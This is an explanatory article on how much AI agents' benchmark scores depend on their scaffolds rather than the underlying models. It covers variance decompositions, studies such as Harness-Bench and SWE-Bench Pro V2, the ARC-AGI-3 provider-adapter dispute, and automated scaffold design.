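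Running out of budget was only part of the problem. When Yang and Shi removed the cap in three of the weaker combinations, the team at best matched the single agent while using 5.5 times as many tokens. The extra agents did not make the work measurably safer either, as the team made about as many wrongful changes to the database as the single agent.

A serious design flaw probably hurt the team's results. The orchestrator had no descriptions of the database tools when it gave orders to the database agent. Only a quarter of its orders to change something went through exactly as written, and 13% named a tool that didn't exist. In a small trial, adding the descriptions raised the share that went through as written to 72%, but Yang and Shi did not repeat the full experiment with this change. A customer conversation also has to proceed one message at a time, so even a well-designed team would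 have gained little from working in parallel.

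## How much of an agent's score comes from the scaffold

In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues proposed measuring a scaffold's benefit by its "compute-equivalent gain", the factor by which developers would have to multiply a model's training compute to get the same improvement on a benchmark. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues returned to the question in August 2026 and reported that some techniques in the 2023 study had gains of 10 to 100. LATS, the tree search agent, had a gain of about 10, meaning it helped about as much as training the model with ten times the compute.

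This measure ignores the cost of running the agent, so it can overstate how much money a scaffold saves compared with training. On HumanEval, the LATS scaffold cost far more than simply retrying the model and solved fewer problems. The measure also compares a model that has a scaffold with the same model without one. On most agent tasks the model with the scaffold will obviously do better, because a bare model can't open a repository or run a test. Recent studies instead replace one scaffold with another and see how much the score changes. Some find that the scaffold affects the score more than the model does, while one attributes only 0.3% of the variation in scores to the scaffold.

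### Dividing up the variance

To compare the two influences, researchers can run every model with every scaffold and then split up the variance of the scores. Suppose there are two of each:

| | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| Model B | 50 | 52 | 51 |
| Average | 45 | 56 | 50.5 |

The variance is the average squared distance from the overall average of 50.5. The four scores are 10.5, 9.5, 0.5 and 1.5 points away from it, so the total variance is (110.25 + 90.25 + 0.25 + 2.25) / 4 = 50.75. This total splits exactly into three parts:

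- The model accounts for 0.25. The two models' averages, 50 and 51, are each 0.5 points from 50.5, and 0.5² = 0.25.
- The scaffold accounts for 30.25. The two scaffolds' averages, 45 and 56, are each 5.5 points from 50.5, and 5.5² = 30.25.
- The interaction accounts for the remaining 20.25. If the two effects simply added up, model A with scaffold 1 would score 50.5 − 0.5 − 5.5 = 44.5. It actually scores 40, which is 4.5 points lower. The other three scores also miss their predictions by 4.5 points, and 4.5² = 20.25.

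The scaffold accounts for 60% of the variance, the model for half a percent, and the interaction between the two for 40%. The choice of model still matters, because model B leads by 10 points with scaffold 1 and model A leads by 8 with scaffold 2. The models look equal only because these leads nearly cancel out in the averages. A leaderboard that used just one of the scaffolds would not show that the ranking reverses with the other.

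In a real experiment, luck adds to the variance too. If each combination runs only once, no calculation can separate luck from the interaction.

### Large effects

On a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with SWE-agent and 34% with a general-purpose scaffold built by the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's team, according to the leaderboard's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025)* page. The project's paper, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, reports the same pattern across other models, with SWE-agent beating the general scaffold in 11 of 12 comparisons on this benchmark. On CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing published research, a specialised scaffold beat the general one in 9 of 12.

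Gundlach and colleagues analysed this leaderboard's data on 18 models. They found that the benchmark and the cost of the run together explained about 52% of the variation in scores, and that adding the scaffold's identity improved the prediction more than adding the model's identity. In the most extreme cases, changing the scaffold gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. The researchers estimate that the price of a given level of AI performance falls about tenfold a year, so such a change would be worth roughly two years of progress.

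Zhang and colleagues make the strongest claim, which they call the "Binding Constraint Thesis". They argue that on long tasks, among models of similar ability, the scaffold often accounts for at least as much of the variance as the model. Their reasoning is that a model sees only what the scaffold puts into its context. If a tool fails and the scaffold reports it ten steps late, even an excellent model will work from wrong information for those ten steps. This is a good argument that a bad scaffold can hold back any model, but it can't show how much real scaffolds differ, so they also ran an experiment.

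One study tested GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with two runs for each combination. The minimal scaffold had wordy tool descriptions, never compressed the context and did not retry failed tool calls. An improved version fixed these three problems. The full version also had the model check its work at every step, monitored for repeated actions, and could return to any of the last ten states.

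| Model | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Scores had an average variance of 18.48 across scaffolds for a given model, 7.8 times the average of 2.37 across models for a given scaffold. Zhang and colleagues also compared each pair of models under each pair of scaffolds, and the models' ranking reversed in six of the nine comparisons. Three of those reversals depend on a lead of half a point, or one attempt out of 200, so they may well be due to chance.

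The scaffold's effect can be larger outside ordinary programming. *SpatialBench* (Workman, Yang and colleagues, 2025) contains 146 problems in spatial biology, the study of where in a tissue different genes are active. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 38.4% with a slightly modified mini-SWE-agent, 48.1% with Claude Code and 61.7% with a scaffold made for biological data. The total gain of 23 points was larger than the 18-point gap between the best and worst of seven models in the basic setup.

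Small models can also be very sensitive to the scaffold. *Pairing Matters* (2026) tested three lightweight models with six scaffolds on 100 coding tasks, and each model's best and worst scores were 28 to 44 points apart. For every model, the six scaffolds together solved 10 to 16 more tasks than the best one alone. That gain may come from having six attempts at each task rather than from the scaffolds having different strengths.

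The broadest comparison, *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026), tested ten models with seven scaffolds on 274 office and software tasks, with partial credit for unfinished work. The gap between the best and worst scaffolds was 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine of the models and 39.2 points for the tenth, a small Qwen model. No scaffold was best for every model.

### Small effects

Anthropic and OpenAI have put a lot of work into their coding scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex, so these might do much better than a research organisation's general scaffolds. METR tested this in February 2026 by comparing time horizons. An agent's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the agent's predicted chance of success falls to a set level, such as 50%.

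METR compared Claude Code with ReAct on Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe on GPT-5. It resampled the data many times and recalculated the time horizons to see how much the results depended on the particular tasks. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

This comparison was not entirely fair to the commercial scaffolds. People mostly use them interactively, and GPT-5 with Codex ended many runs by offering to do more work if the user wanted, even though these runs had no user. METR also thought its adaptations of the two scaffolds could be better. Raising Claude Code's token limit from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the result, so a shortage of tokens probably didn't hold the scores down. Either company's scaffold could still have a moderate advantage, but a dramatic one looks unlikely.

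Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) found an even smaller effect from the scaffold in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. They repaired or removed the faulty tasks in SWE-bench Pro, which left 642, and ran three open models with mini-SWE-agent, Pi and OpenCode. Pi and OpenCode have dedicated tools for reading, searching and editing files, which mini-SWE-agent lacks.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
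| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

Dan and colleagues then divided up the variance. The task accounted for 31.7%, the model for 2.65%, the scaffold for 0.29% and the interaction between model and scaffold for 0.36%. The remaining 65% was unexplained variation from one attempt to the next.

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two Chinese models with three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% with Goose and 50% with either OpenCode or OpenHands. MiniMax M2.5 solved 38% with Goose and 46% with the other two. Most of these differences could easily have been due to chance. Vats and Golev gave all three scaffolds nearly the same instructions, including four skill files. Using similar instructions makes the test cleaner but removes one of the main ways scaffolds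 normally differ.

### Single attempts and average scores

The 0.29% in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* does not necessarily contradict the results of Zhang and colleagues, because the two studies analyzed different kinds of variance. Zhang and colleagues analyzed the variance of average scores, while *SWE-Bench Pro V2* analyzed the variance of single attempts, each of which either solves its task or fails. Single attempts vary far more, because some tasks are harder than others and because an agent can solve a task once and fail it the next time. Averaging over hundreds of tasks removes most of this variation.

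The choice of scaffold can account for a small share of the variance in scores and still make a difference that matters to developers. Suppose one scaffold solves 45% of tasks and another solves 55%. Most developers would switch for a gain of 10 points. Each scaffold's average is 5 points from the overall average of 50%, so the choice of scaffold contributes a variance of 25. If each attempt is scored as 0 or 100 and a fraction p of attempts succeed, the total variance is 10,000 × p(1 − p), which is 2,500 when p is 0.5. The choice of scaffold therefore accounts for only 1% of the total variance.

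Both studies published enough numbers to calculate the shares either way:

| Study | Variance of | Model | Scaffold | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | average scores | 2.9% | 87.5% | 9.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues | single attempts | 0.02% | 0.7% | 0.07% |
| Dan and colleagues | average scores | 80% | 9% | 11% |
| Dan and colleagues | single attempts | 2.65% | 0.29% | 0.36% |

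The scaffold explains less than 1% of the variance in single attempts in both studies, even though Zhang and colleagues present their result as evidence that scaffolds matter enormously. This removes most of the apparent contradiction between the studies, but the scaffold still mattered more than the model in one and less in the other, however one calculates it.

The estimate can also depend on the statistical method. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) applied five methods to data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Across the whole leaderboard, the scaffold and the model accounted for similar shares of the variation (1.4% to 4.0% for the scaffold and 1.5% to 3.3% for the model). On the small version of SWE-bench Verified, however, estimates of the scaffold's share ranged from 7% to 65%. Three methods gave the scaffold a larger share than the model, and two gave it a smaller one. The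 leaderboard's paper used only two scaffolds on that benchmark, which is very little evidence of how much scaffolds vary in general.

### Weak and ill-suited scaffolds

How much a scaffold appears to add depends on what it is compared with. Zhang and colleagues made their minimal scaffold deliberately bare. Averaged over the three models, the full scaffold beat the minimal one by 10 points but the improved one by only 5, so about half of the gain they found came from the bareness of the minimal scaffold. Gundlach and colleagues point out that their own results also depend on the baseline, and that many of their scaffolds would have looked amazing if they had compared everything with one that had no tools.

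However, the general scaffold that scored 34% with Sonnet 4.5 did much better than a specialized one on GAIA. The same model scored 74.5% with it and 30.9% with Open Deep Research, a scaffold designed for searching the web, which cost 2.5 times as much. The large gaps in both directions suggest that a scaffold can be a very poor fit for a particular model and task. Gundlach and colleagues found that Open Deep Research helped some models on GAIA and hurt others.

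A small mismatch between a model and its scaffold can lower the model's score substantially. In *Harness-Bench*, Qwen scored 65.1 with OpenCode and 25.9 with Goose. OpenCode has a tool for reading files, while Goose requires agents to read text files through the shell. Yao and colleagues inspected 261 of Qwen's runs with each scaffold and found that in Goose, the model called nonexistent tools 69 times. All but one of these calls were for `read` or `read_file`. Other models switched to the shell and carried on. The failed calls can't explain the whole gap, since they occurred on only 33 tasks. Qwen also tended to keep reasoning in Goose without writing down a plan or producing the required files.

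In *SpatialBench*, the basic setup may have let the model stop too soon. Opus 4.5 averaged only 2.8 steps per problem and finished over a third of its runs in a single step. It solved 26% of problems when it took one step and 50% when it took six or more. The problems may have differed in difficulty, but the scaffolds that did better also gained most on work that needs many steps. With the biology scaffold, for example, the success rate on grouping similar cells rose from 33% to 66%.

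Software faults can also lower a scaffold's score. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* used language models to read the records of runs on three benchmarks, and found that in about 40% of failed tasks the agent had run into at least one obstacle, such as a crashing browser or a missing file.

The studies with small effects mostly compared scaffolds that worked properly. METR routinely uses both of the scaffolds it compared, and Dan and colleagues patched the test environments so that Pi and OpenCode would install. *Harness-Bench* also fits this explanation. Without Qwen and Gemma, the two small models that ran locally, six of its seven scaffolds have average scores within 1.5 points of each other, and only Nanobot is clearly worse, by about 3 points.

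Scaffolds that suit the model and the task seem to differ by about 10 points at most, and often by much less. Lewis found a large gap between two scaffolds when the context window was small, and almost none between the same two when it was large.

### Scaffolds tuned to a benchmark

People who build a specialised scaffold usually know what the test looks like, and in the worst case they include the answers in the scaffold. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* team planned to use a scaffold from the official repository of TAU-bench, a customer service benchmark. After paying for the runs, the team discovered that the scaffold's worked examples were test questions and had to discard the results.

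LatchBio built both *SpatialBench* and the scaffold that won on it. That scaffold's 61.7% score may reflect real knowledge of biological data, knowledge of these 146 problems, or both. The result for Claude Code is more reassuring because it is a general coding scaffold that LatchBio did not design, and it still added 10 points.

One way to check whether a model works better with a particular scaffold is to choose the scaffold on some tasks and test it on others. Yao and colleagues did this with their seven scaffolds, picking the best one for each model on part of the tasks. On the remaining tasks, the average score was within 0.14 points of the score with a single scaffold for all models, though the share of tasks completed in full was about 2.5 points higher. Much of the apparent match between models and scaffolds therefore seems to have been luck or specific to certain tasks, so the match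 seems less important than the raw scores suggest, at least for partial credit.

A developer can also fit the model to the scaffold. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that Anthropic trains Claude inside Claude Code and adjusts both together, which outsiders couldn't easily copy. They note that the pair does exceptionally well on CORE-Bench Hard, where Sonnet 4.5 scored 62% with Claude Code, compared with 38% and 33% with two other scaffolds. In *EverydayBench* (2026), a set of 77 everyday digital tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna passed 32% with the company's own scaffold, Codex, and between 13% and 22% with three others. But neither company's scaffold helped its own model on METR's tasks, which is evidence against a general advantage from pairing them. METR tested Codex with the ordinary GPT-5, though, and thinks a version trained for Codex might use the scaffold much better.

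Grading can also change a score by as much as a scaffold does. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard lists Opus 4.5 with Claude Code at 77.8% on CORE-Bench Hard with automatic grading and 95.5% after manual grading. If a grader rejects correct work from one scaffold more often than from another, the gap in scores will look like a difference in ability.

### The range of models compared

Zhang and colleagues chose their three models for their similar scores on a public coding leaderboard, so the choice of model was almost certain to account for little of the variance. They state that their thesis applies only to models of comparable ability. Dan and colleagues included Inkling, which scored about 8 points below the other two models, and found that the choice of model mattered most.

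The scores in *Harness-Bench* make it possible to see how much this choice matters, because one can leave models out and repeat the calculation. These are the shares of the variance in average scores:

| Models included | Model | Scaffold | Interaction and luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 51% | 11% | 38% |
| All except Qwen | 71% | 11% | 17% |
| All except Qwen and Gemma | 31% | 28% | 41% |

The scaffolds and tasks are the same in all these rows. Removing Qwen, which did terribly in Goose and Nanobot, cuts the interaction's share by more than half. Also removing Gemma, the last model clearly weaker than the rest, lowers the share due to the choice of model from 71% to 31%.

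How much of an agent's performance comes from the scaffold therefore depends on which models and scaffolds are compared. Someone choosing between leading models may gain as much from a better scaffold as from a better model, but someone considering a small model that runs on a laptop should worry first about the model, and then about whether the scaffold suits it. Zhang and colleagues admit that nobody has a principled measure of how different two scaffolds are, so a researcher can change the scaffold's share just by including a worse one.

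### Scores near the ceiling

If two scaffolds both solve nearly every task in a benchmark, their scores can't differ much. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 scored between 95.6% and 97.7% with every scaffold in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, so even a perfect scaffold could have added only a few points. SWE-bench Verified also leaves little room for a better scaffold to help. By September 2026, Vals AI listed three models above 96% on it with mini-SWE-agent, a very simple scaffold.

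Dan and colleagues also looked separately at 51 hard tasks, where scores had more room to differ. GLM-5.3 solved 43 with mini-SWE-agent and 44 with each of the other scaffolds. Depending on the scaffold, Kimi K3 solved 41 to 45 and Inkling 21 to 32. Vats and Golev's models solved only 38% to 50% of their tasks, yet changing the scaffold moved a model's score by no more than 8 points. Scores near the maximum therefore hide some of the effect of scaffolds in recent tests, but they aren't the only reason the effects are small.

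On harder tests, leading models can still do noticeably better with one scaffold than with another. *Zero2Repo* (2026) has agents build whole code repositories from scratch. GPT-6 Astra solved 15 of 17 tasks with one scaffold and 12 with the other, while Claude Opus 5.5 solved 14 and 11. Both gaps are 18 percentage points, but each combination of model and scaffold had only one counted run per task. A task counts as solved only if every hidden test passes, and of 121 failed runs that the researchers examined, 80 passed at least 95% of the tests. Luck, or a scaffold that prevents one small mistake, could turn many such failures into successes.

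### Accuracy and cost

A scaffold can raise a score simply by using more compute. With Sonnet 4.5, SWE-agent solved twice as many tasks as the general scaffold, but its runs cost $506 in total instead of $128, or about $15 per solved task instead of $7.50. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* also reports that the general scaffold was cheaper in 20 of 24 comparisons. Some of the 34-point gap may therefore reflect extra compute, though Sonnet's GAIA results show that a more expensive scaffold can also score much lower.

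Gundlach and colleagues found such large effects partly because they took cost into account. They count a scaffold that gets the same score for a tenth of the price as a big improvement, though it would make no difference in a study of accuracy alone.

Vats and Golev report the most dramatic difference in cost. OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, although their success rates were similar:

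| Scaffold | Tokens per solved task, Qwen | Tokens per solved task, MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Goose | 28,142 | 36,950 |
| OpenHands | 841,201 | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 1,147,740 | 1,546,977 |

Goose's token totals are hard to believe. With Qwen, they come to only about 750 tokens per turn, over runs that averaged 18 turns. A scaffold that re-sends the whole record with every call should need far more. Vats and Golev took Goose's totals from a different kind of report than the other two scaffolds', and they mention accounting as one possible reason for the gap, though they argue that the result holds up anyway. *Harness-Bench* found a much smaller gap. Goose averaged 249,000 tokens per task and OpenCode 331,000, and Goose cost slightly more in dollars. Most of the 40-fold difference is therefore probably an artefact of how Goose counts tokens. OpenHands and OpenCode, whose totals Vats and Golev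 calculated in the same way, differed by a factor of 1.4 to 1.8.

Differences of about two- or threefold look more typical. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with Pi and 2.6 million with mini-SWE-agent, although its scores were only 1.5 points apart. GLM-5.3 used between 3.5 and 3.7 million with every scaffold, so the scaffold's effect on token use also depends on the model. In *Harness-Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol cost three times as much with Nanobot as with OpenClaw, and its score was 6.6 points lower. Nanobot made 38 requests to the model per task, compared with 11 for OpenClaw, and used many of them to fetch information that the agent had already seen.

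## Whether stronger models need less scaffolding

SWE-agent's developers designed special commands for GPT-4 Turbo in 2024 and later dropped most of them because newer models did well without them. Some people expect the same to happen to scaffolds in general. They often cite "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods that benefit from more computing power tend to beat methods built on human insight into a problem. On this view, a planning prompt or a team of subagents makes up for something the model does badly, and a better model won't need it.

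Others think the useful scaffold changes but does not go away. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model, however good, can work only with what the scaffold puts into its context. OpenAI took a similar position in a 2026 dispute over its scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the company argued that a benchmark never measures only the model, because the technical setup always affects the result.

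Each side is clearly right about some parts of a scaffold. A model that no longer makes broken edits doesn't need a linter to reject them, but even a perfect model can't run a program without software that lets it. The two sides disagree about other parts, such as planning, memory, checking and delegation. If those parts only make up for models' weaknesses, elaborate scaffolds should outperform simple ones by less as models improve.

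### Ten models with two scaffolds

The lead of elaborate scaffolds over simpler ones has shrunk on bug fixing. Hu and colleagues compared public SWE-bench Verified scores for models that had run with both mini-SWE-agent and a more elaborate scaffold. OpenHands' lead over mini-SWE-agent fell from 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 5.5 with the next model, Claude 4 Sonnet, and SWE-agent's lead fell from 9.6 points to 4.1.

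They then ran their own experiment with five Qwen models and five DeepSeek models, ranked by coding ability. They tested each model with both mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, a full-featured coding product. On 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent fell from 6 percentage points (18 tasks) with the weakest Qwen model to 2.67 points (8 tasks) with the strongest.

The pattern was less regular for the DeepSeek models. OpenCode barely helped DeepSeek-R1, one of the oldest, and helped the middling models more. The newest, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 34.3% with OpenCode and 33.7% with mini-SWE-agent, a difference of two tasks. Hu and colleagues suggest that a weak model can't make good use of a complicated scaffold, while a strong one can fix many bugs without it. R1 averaged only 9 steps per task in OpenCode, whereas DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 75.

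The results were different on harder tasks. Hu and colleagues also used 70 tasks from ProgramBench, where agents write whole programs, and the 54 tasks of GitTaskBench, where agents must work out how to use an existing repository for a practical job. On ProgramBench, only the newest model in each family consistently did better with OpenCode. On GitTaskBench, the benefit began with the second-strongest Qwen model and the middle DeepSeek model.

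On all 200 ProgramBench tasks, which involve writing programs, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 8.8 points with Qwen3.7-Max and 7.3 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The same DeepSeek model gained less than a point from OpenCode when fixing bugs. Stronger models also seemed to get more out of OpenCode's tools. On SWE-bench Pro, every Qwen model took about 37 steps per task with OpenCode, but the number of tool calls rose from 40 for the weakest model to 72 for the strongest.

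All ten models ran with extended reasoning turned off, although people normally leave it on for agent work. The differences on GitTaskBench come from very few tasks. Hu and colleagues also think developers may have trained recent models on tasks like those in SWE-bench, which would reduce the need for a scaffold on that benchmark but not elsewhere.

Scores on Terminal-Bench 2 also give little sign that scaffolds matter less to strong models. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) lists public results in which the Terminus-KIRA scaffold beat the Terminus 2 scaffold by 5.4 points with Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 11.8 points with the much stronger Opus 4.6.

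### Why the same scaffold can help one model and hurt another

A scaffold's benefit can shrink even if it fixes the same share of failures as before, because a better model has fewer failures to fix. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TransHarness*, give a formula for this. Suppose an agent solves a fraction p of its tasks. A new scaffold rescues a fraction r of the tasks that the agent used to fail, and breaks a fraction q of those it used to solve. The change in its success rate is:

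Δ = (1 − p)r − pq

Suppose a scaffold turns 20% of an agent's failures into successes and 10% of its successes into failures. If the agent solves 30% of its tasks without the scaffold, adding it changes the success rate by 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.1, a gain of 11 percentage points. If the agent already solves 80%, the change is 0.2 × 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.1, a loss of 4 points. At 80%, the scaffold raises the success rate only if it fixes failures at more than four times the rate at which it breaks successes.

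This fits the results on bug fixing, but it doesn't explain why weaker models got so little from OpenCode on ProgramBench, where they had plenty of failures left. To explain that, r must also depend on the model, because the model must be good enough to use what the scaffold offers. An elaborate scaffold would then help most on tasks that are hard for a model but not hopeless. As models improve, there are still such tasks, but they are harder ones, so a scaffold that was useful last year may now help only on work that nobody would have given an agent then.

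### The GAIA predictions

Starace registered four predictions before collecting data on the two easier levels of GAIA. The study included ReAct, the planner-actor-rater setup, and a scaffold in which the model writes a complete plan and then carries it out from a fresh prompt. Five models tried each question three times with each scaffold.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| For at least one model, scaffolds differ by 10 points or more on the easiest level | Correct: 23 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 |
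| Stronger models are less sensitive to the scaffold | Wrong overall |
| Planner, actor and rater beat ReAct on the middle level but not the easiest | Mostly correct for Claude models, not for the others |
| Planning first helps most on tasks with files to read | Wrong |

Among the Claude models, the second prediction held on the easiest level, where the gap between the best and worst scaffolds was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. It did not hold on the middle level, where the gaps were 26, 22 and 28. Opus, the strongest of the three, scored 56% there with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. As in the experiment with OpenCode, the strong model needed the scaffold only on the harder tasks.

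The 28-point gap is probably too large, though. These figures leave out runs that failed because of a software fault in Anthropic's web tool. The fault mostly affected the two more structured scaffolds, so leaving out those runs may have given them an easier mix of questions. If the runs count as failures, the gap for Opus falls to 14 points. The ReAct agents also used different tools, which may explain part of the gap.

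The two structured scaffolds did have the same tools, and their results show that a scaffold can be a poor fit for a weak model. Haiku scored only 22.6% on the easiest level with the scaffold that made it plan everything first, 23 points below its best result. With the same scaffold, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86% on the middle level, at the lowest cost per correct answer of any combination.

Planning first had a clear extra benefit on file-reading tasks in only one of ten combinations of model and level, and that result disappeared when the faulty runs were excluded. But Starace's test of this prediction was weak, because it included only 16 file-reading tasks, and Gemini and GPT-5.5 had already solved all the middle-level ones with ReAct.

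### ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize, a nonprofit that makes tests of reasoning, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how many levels a player completes and how many actions they use compared with people. At launch, people could solve every game, while leading models scored under 1%.

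ARC Prize bases its official scores on unpublished games and uses a deliberately minimal scaffold. The model sees the game, chooses an action, and can write notes for later turns. Even this scaffold changed after launch. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* announced a top score of 1.5%, at a cost of over $10,000, and linked to a new version of the standard prompt that explicitly invited the model to keep notes.

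OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 7.8%. In *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, OpenAI blamed the scaffold, which discarded the model's private reasoning after each action and cut off the oldest part of the record when the record grew too long. Suppose a model works out over twenty turns that a red tile opens a door. The record may still contain the moves, but the model has to work out the rule again unless it put the conclusion in its notes.

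OpenAI had trained its models to keep their reasoning, and its own products do so. It therefore ran the games with the reasoning kept and with compaction instead of cutting. ARC Prize replied that it avoids company-specific settings in its official scores to keep comparisons fair. That is a reasonable goal, but the same scaffold doesn't suit every model equally well, as the results on GAIA and in *Harness-Bench* also show.

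ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* labels each result "Standard" or "Provider Adapter". The Provider Adapter setup preserves the model's reasoning and compacts long conversations. For the previous test, ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize (2025) similarly listed commercial models separately from systems that other developers had built around a model.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported both scores. The November figures for GPT-6.2 Astra also come from ARC Prize, as quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb".

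| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% ($26,000) | 99.9% ($19,000) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, is only partly fair. The adapter contains no strategies for the games and does no planning. It only lets the model keep its own reasoning, and it made the run cheaper.

Most of the progress since March came from better models. The top score with only the standard scaffold rose from under 1% to 70.3% in eight months, and the revised prompt can hardly explain much of that gain. Stronger models may also be better at writing down what they need. ARC Prize saw GPT-6 Astra turn the games' mechanics into logical rules and develop its own shorthand, which would make its notes very efficient.

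Even so, GPT-6.2 Astra lost about 30 points when the scaffold discarded the model's reasoning. This is good evidence that a strong model still needs something to preserve its state over a long task. But developers may no longer have to build that part themselves, because OpenAI's API can keep the reasoning and compact the conversation for them.

Other developers have reported near-perfect scores with a weaker model and more elaborate scaffolds. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a run with Claude Opus 5, whose official score was 30.16%. A visual scaffold called VISTA reached 100% on all 25 public games with the same model. But the public games are easier than the unpublished ones, and developers can study them while building a scaffold. A more elaborate scaffold also doesn't always help. ARC Prize (2026), announcing the winners of a contest on these games,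 notes that one entry did best with "all of the extra machinery" turned off.

### Scaffolds that models write

The bitter lesson may count only against scaffolds that people design by hand. In 2024, Shengran Hu, Cong Lu and Jeff Clune introduced ADAS (Automated Design of Agentic Systems), in which a language model writes new agents as functions in code, drawing on the ones it has already found. They tested it on fairly short problems, such as school mathematics and questions about a passage of text.

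*Meta-Harness* applies the idea to a whole scaffold:

1. A coding agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, looks through a folder that contains the code, scores and full run records of every scaffold so far.
2. It works out why some of them failed and writes a new one.
3. The system runs the new scaffold on a set of tasks, always with the same model.
4. It saves the code, scores and records in the folder and returns to step 1.

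A typical search tries about 60 scaffolds. In one set of classification tasks, the best scaffold got 56.7% right when the coding agent could read the full records, but 41.3% when the agent had only code and scores. Adding written summaries to the code and scores gave 38.7%, so the summaries evidently left out the useful parts of the records.

Lee and colleagues see this as part of a common pattern in machine learning, in which "stronger general-purpose agents can outperform hand-engineered solutions". On new test questions from the same classification tasks, their scaffold scored 48.6%, compared with 40.9% for the best hand-designed one. On Terminal-Bench 2, Opus 4.6 scored 76.4% with their scaffold and 74.7% with Terminus-KIRA, one of the scaffolds the search started from. But they searched and tested on the same 89 tasks, and the 1.7-point gain amounts to fewer than two tasks.

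Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, tested a similar method, AHE, more strictly. They used 45 Terminal-Bench tasks to improve the scaffold, 10 to choose a version and 34 others to test it. The average score of three models was 63.2% both before and after. Even without this split, the method did worse than retrying with the original scaffold. With five attempts and the real tests as a verifier, the original scaffold solved 82% of the tasks, while AHE solved 79% at some point during its search.

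The same researchers got much better results on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, where the agent could rewrite its own notes, skills and tools while it played. Opus 4.8 scored 77.5 with this ability and 43.3 without it, while the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra scored 38.2 with it and 21.1 without. Both scores rose by about 80%, but Opus gained twice as many points. One tool the agents wrote compares two frames of a game to show what an action changed. Each scaffold was for a single game, so the results don't show that the agents had found a generally better design.

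### Transfer between models

Developers who expect to upgrade their model need to know whether a scaffold that suits it will also suit the next one. In *Meta-Harness*, Lee and colleagues searched for a way of retrieving solved examples to help with olympiad-level mathematics, using one small open model. The method they found raised the scores of that model and four others by an average of 4.7 points over using no examples. Plain keyword search achieved most of that gain, and the discovered method scored only 1.3 points higher.

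In *VeRO*, Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) had coding agents improve scaffolds for GPT-4.1 mini and then swapped in other models. Their best customer service scaffold transferred very well, raising GPT-4.1's score from 55% to 79% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 59% to 81%. The same optimiser's best GAIA scaffold raised GPT-4.1's score by 7 points and a small Qwen model's by 8, but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 6. A scaffold for science questions lowered Sonnet 4.5's score by 5 points.

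The coding agents generally improved performance on tasks that required tools, but barely improved it on mathematics and science questions, which depend mostly on the model's reasoning. After the first round of changes, they tried rewording the prompt more than half the time. They gained less when they started with a good scaffold. On GAIA, the largest improvement was 11.5 points from a minimal scaffold and 6.9 from a more sophisticated one.

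*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how well models can improve scaffolds, tests more directly whether stronger models benefit less from scaffolding. It started with a scaffold that had little more than a shell and gave a designing model up to 20 rounds to improve it for search, office and general tasks. It repeated this process for three different models that would do the tasks.

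| Model doing the tasks | Starting scaffold | After redesign by Qwen3.7-Max | After redesign by GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 13.9 | 27.9 | 29.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 29.7 | 41.5 | 43.5 |
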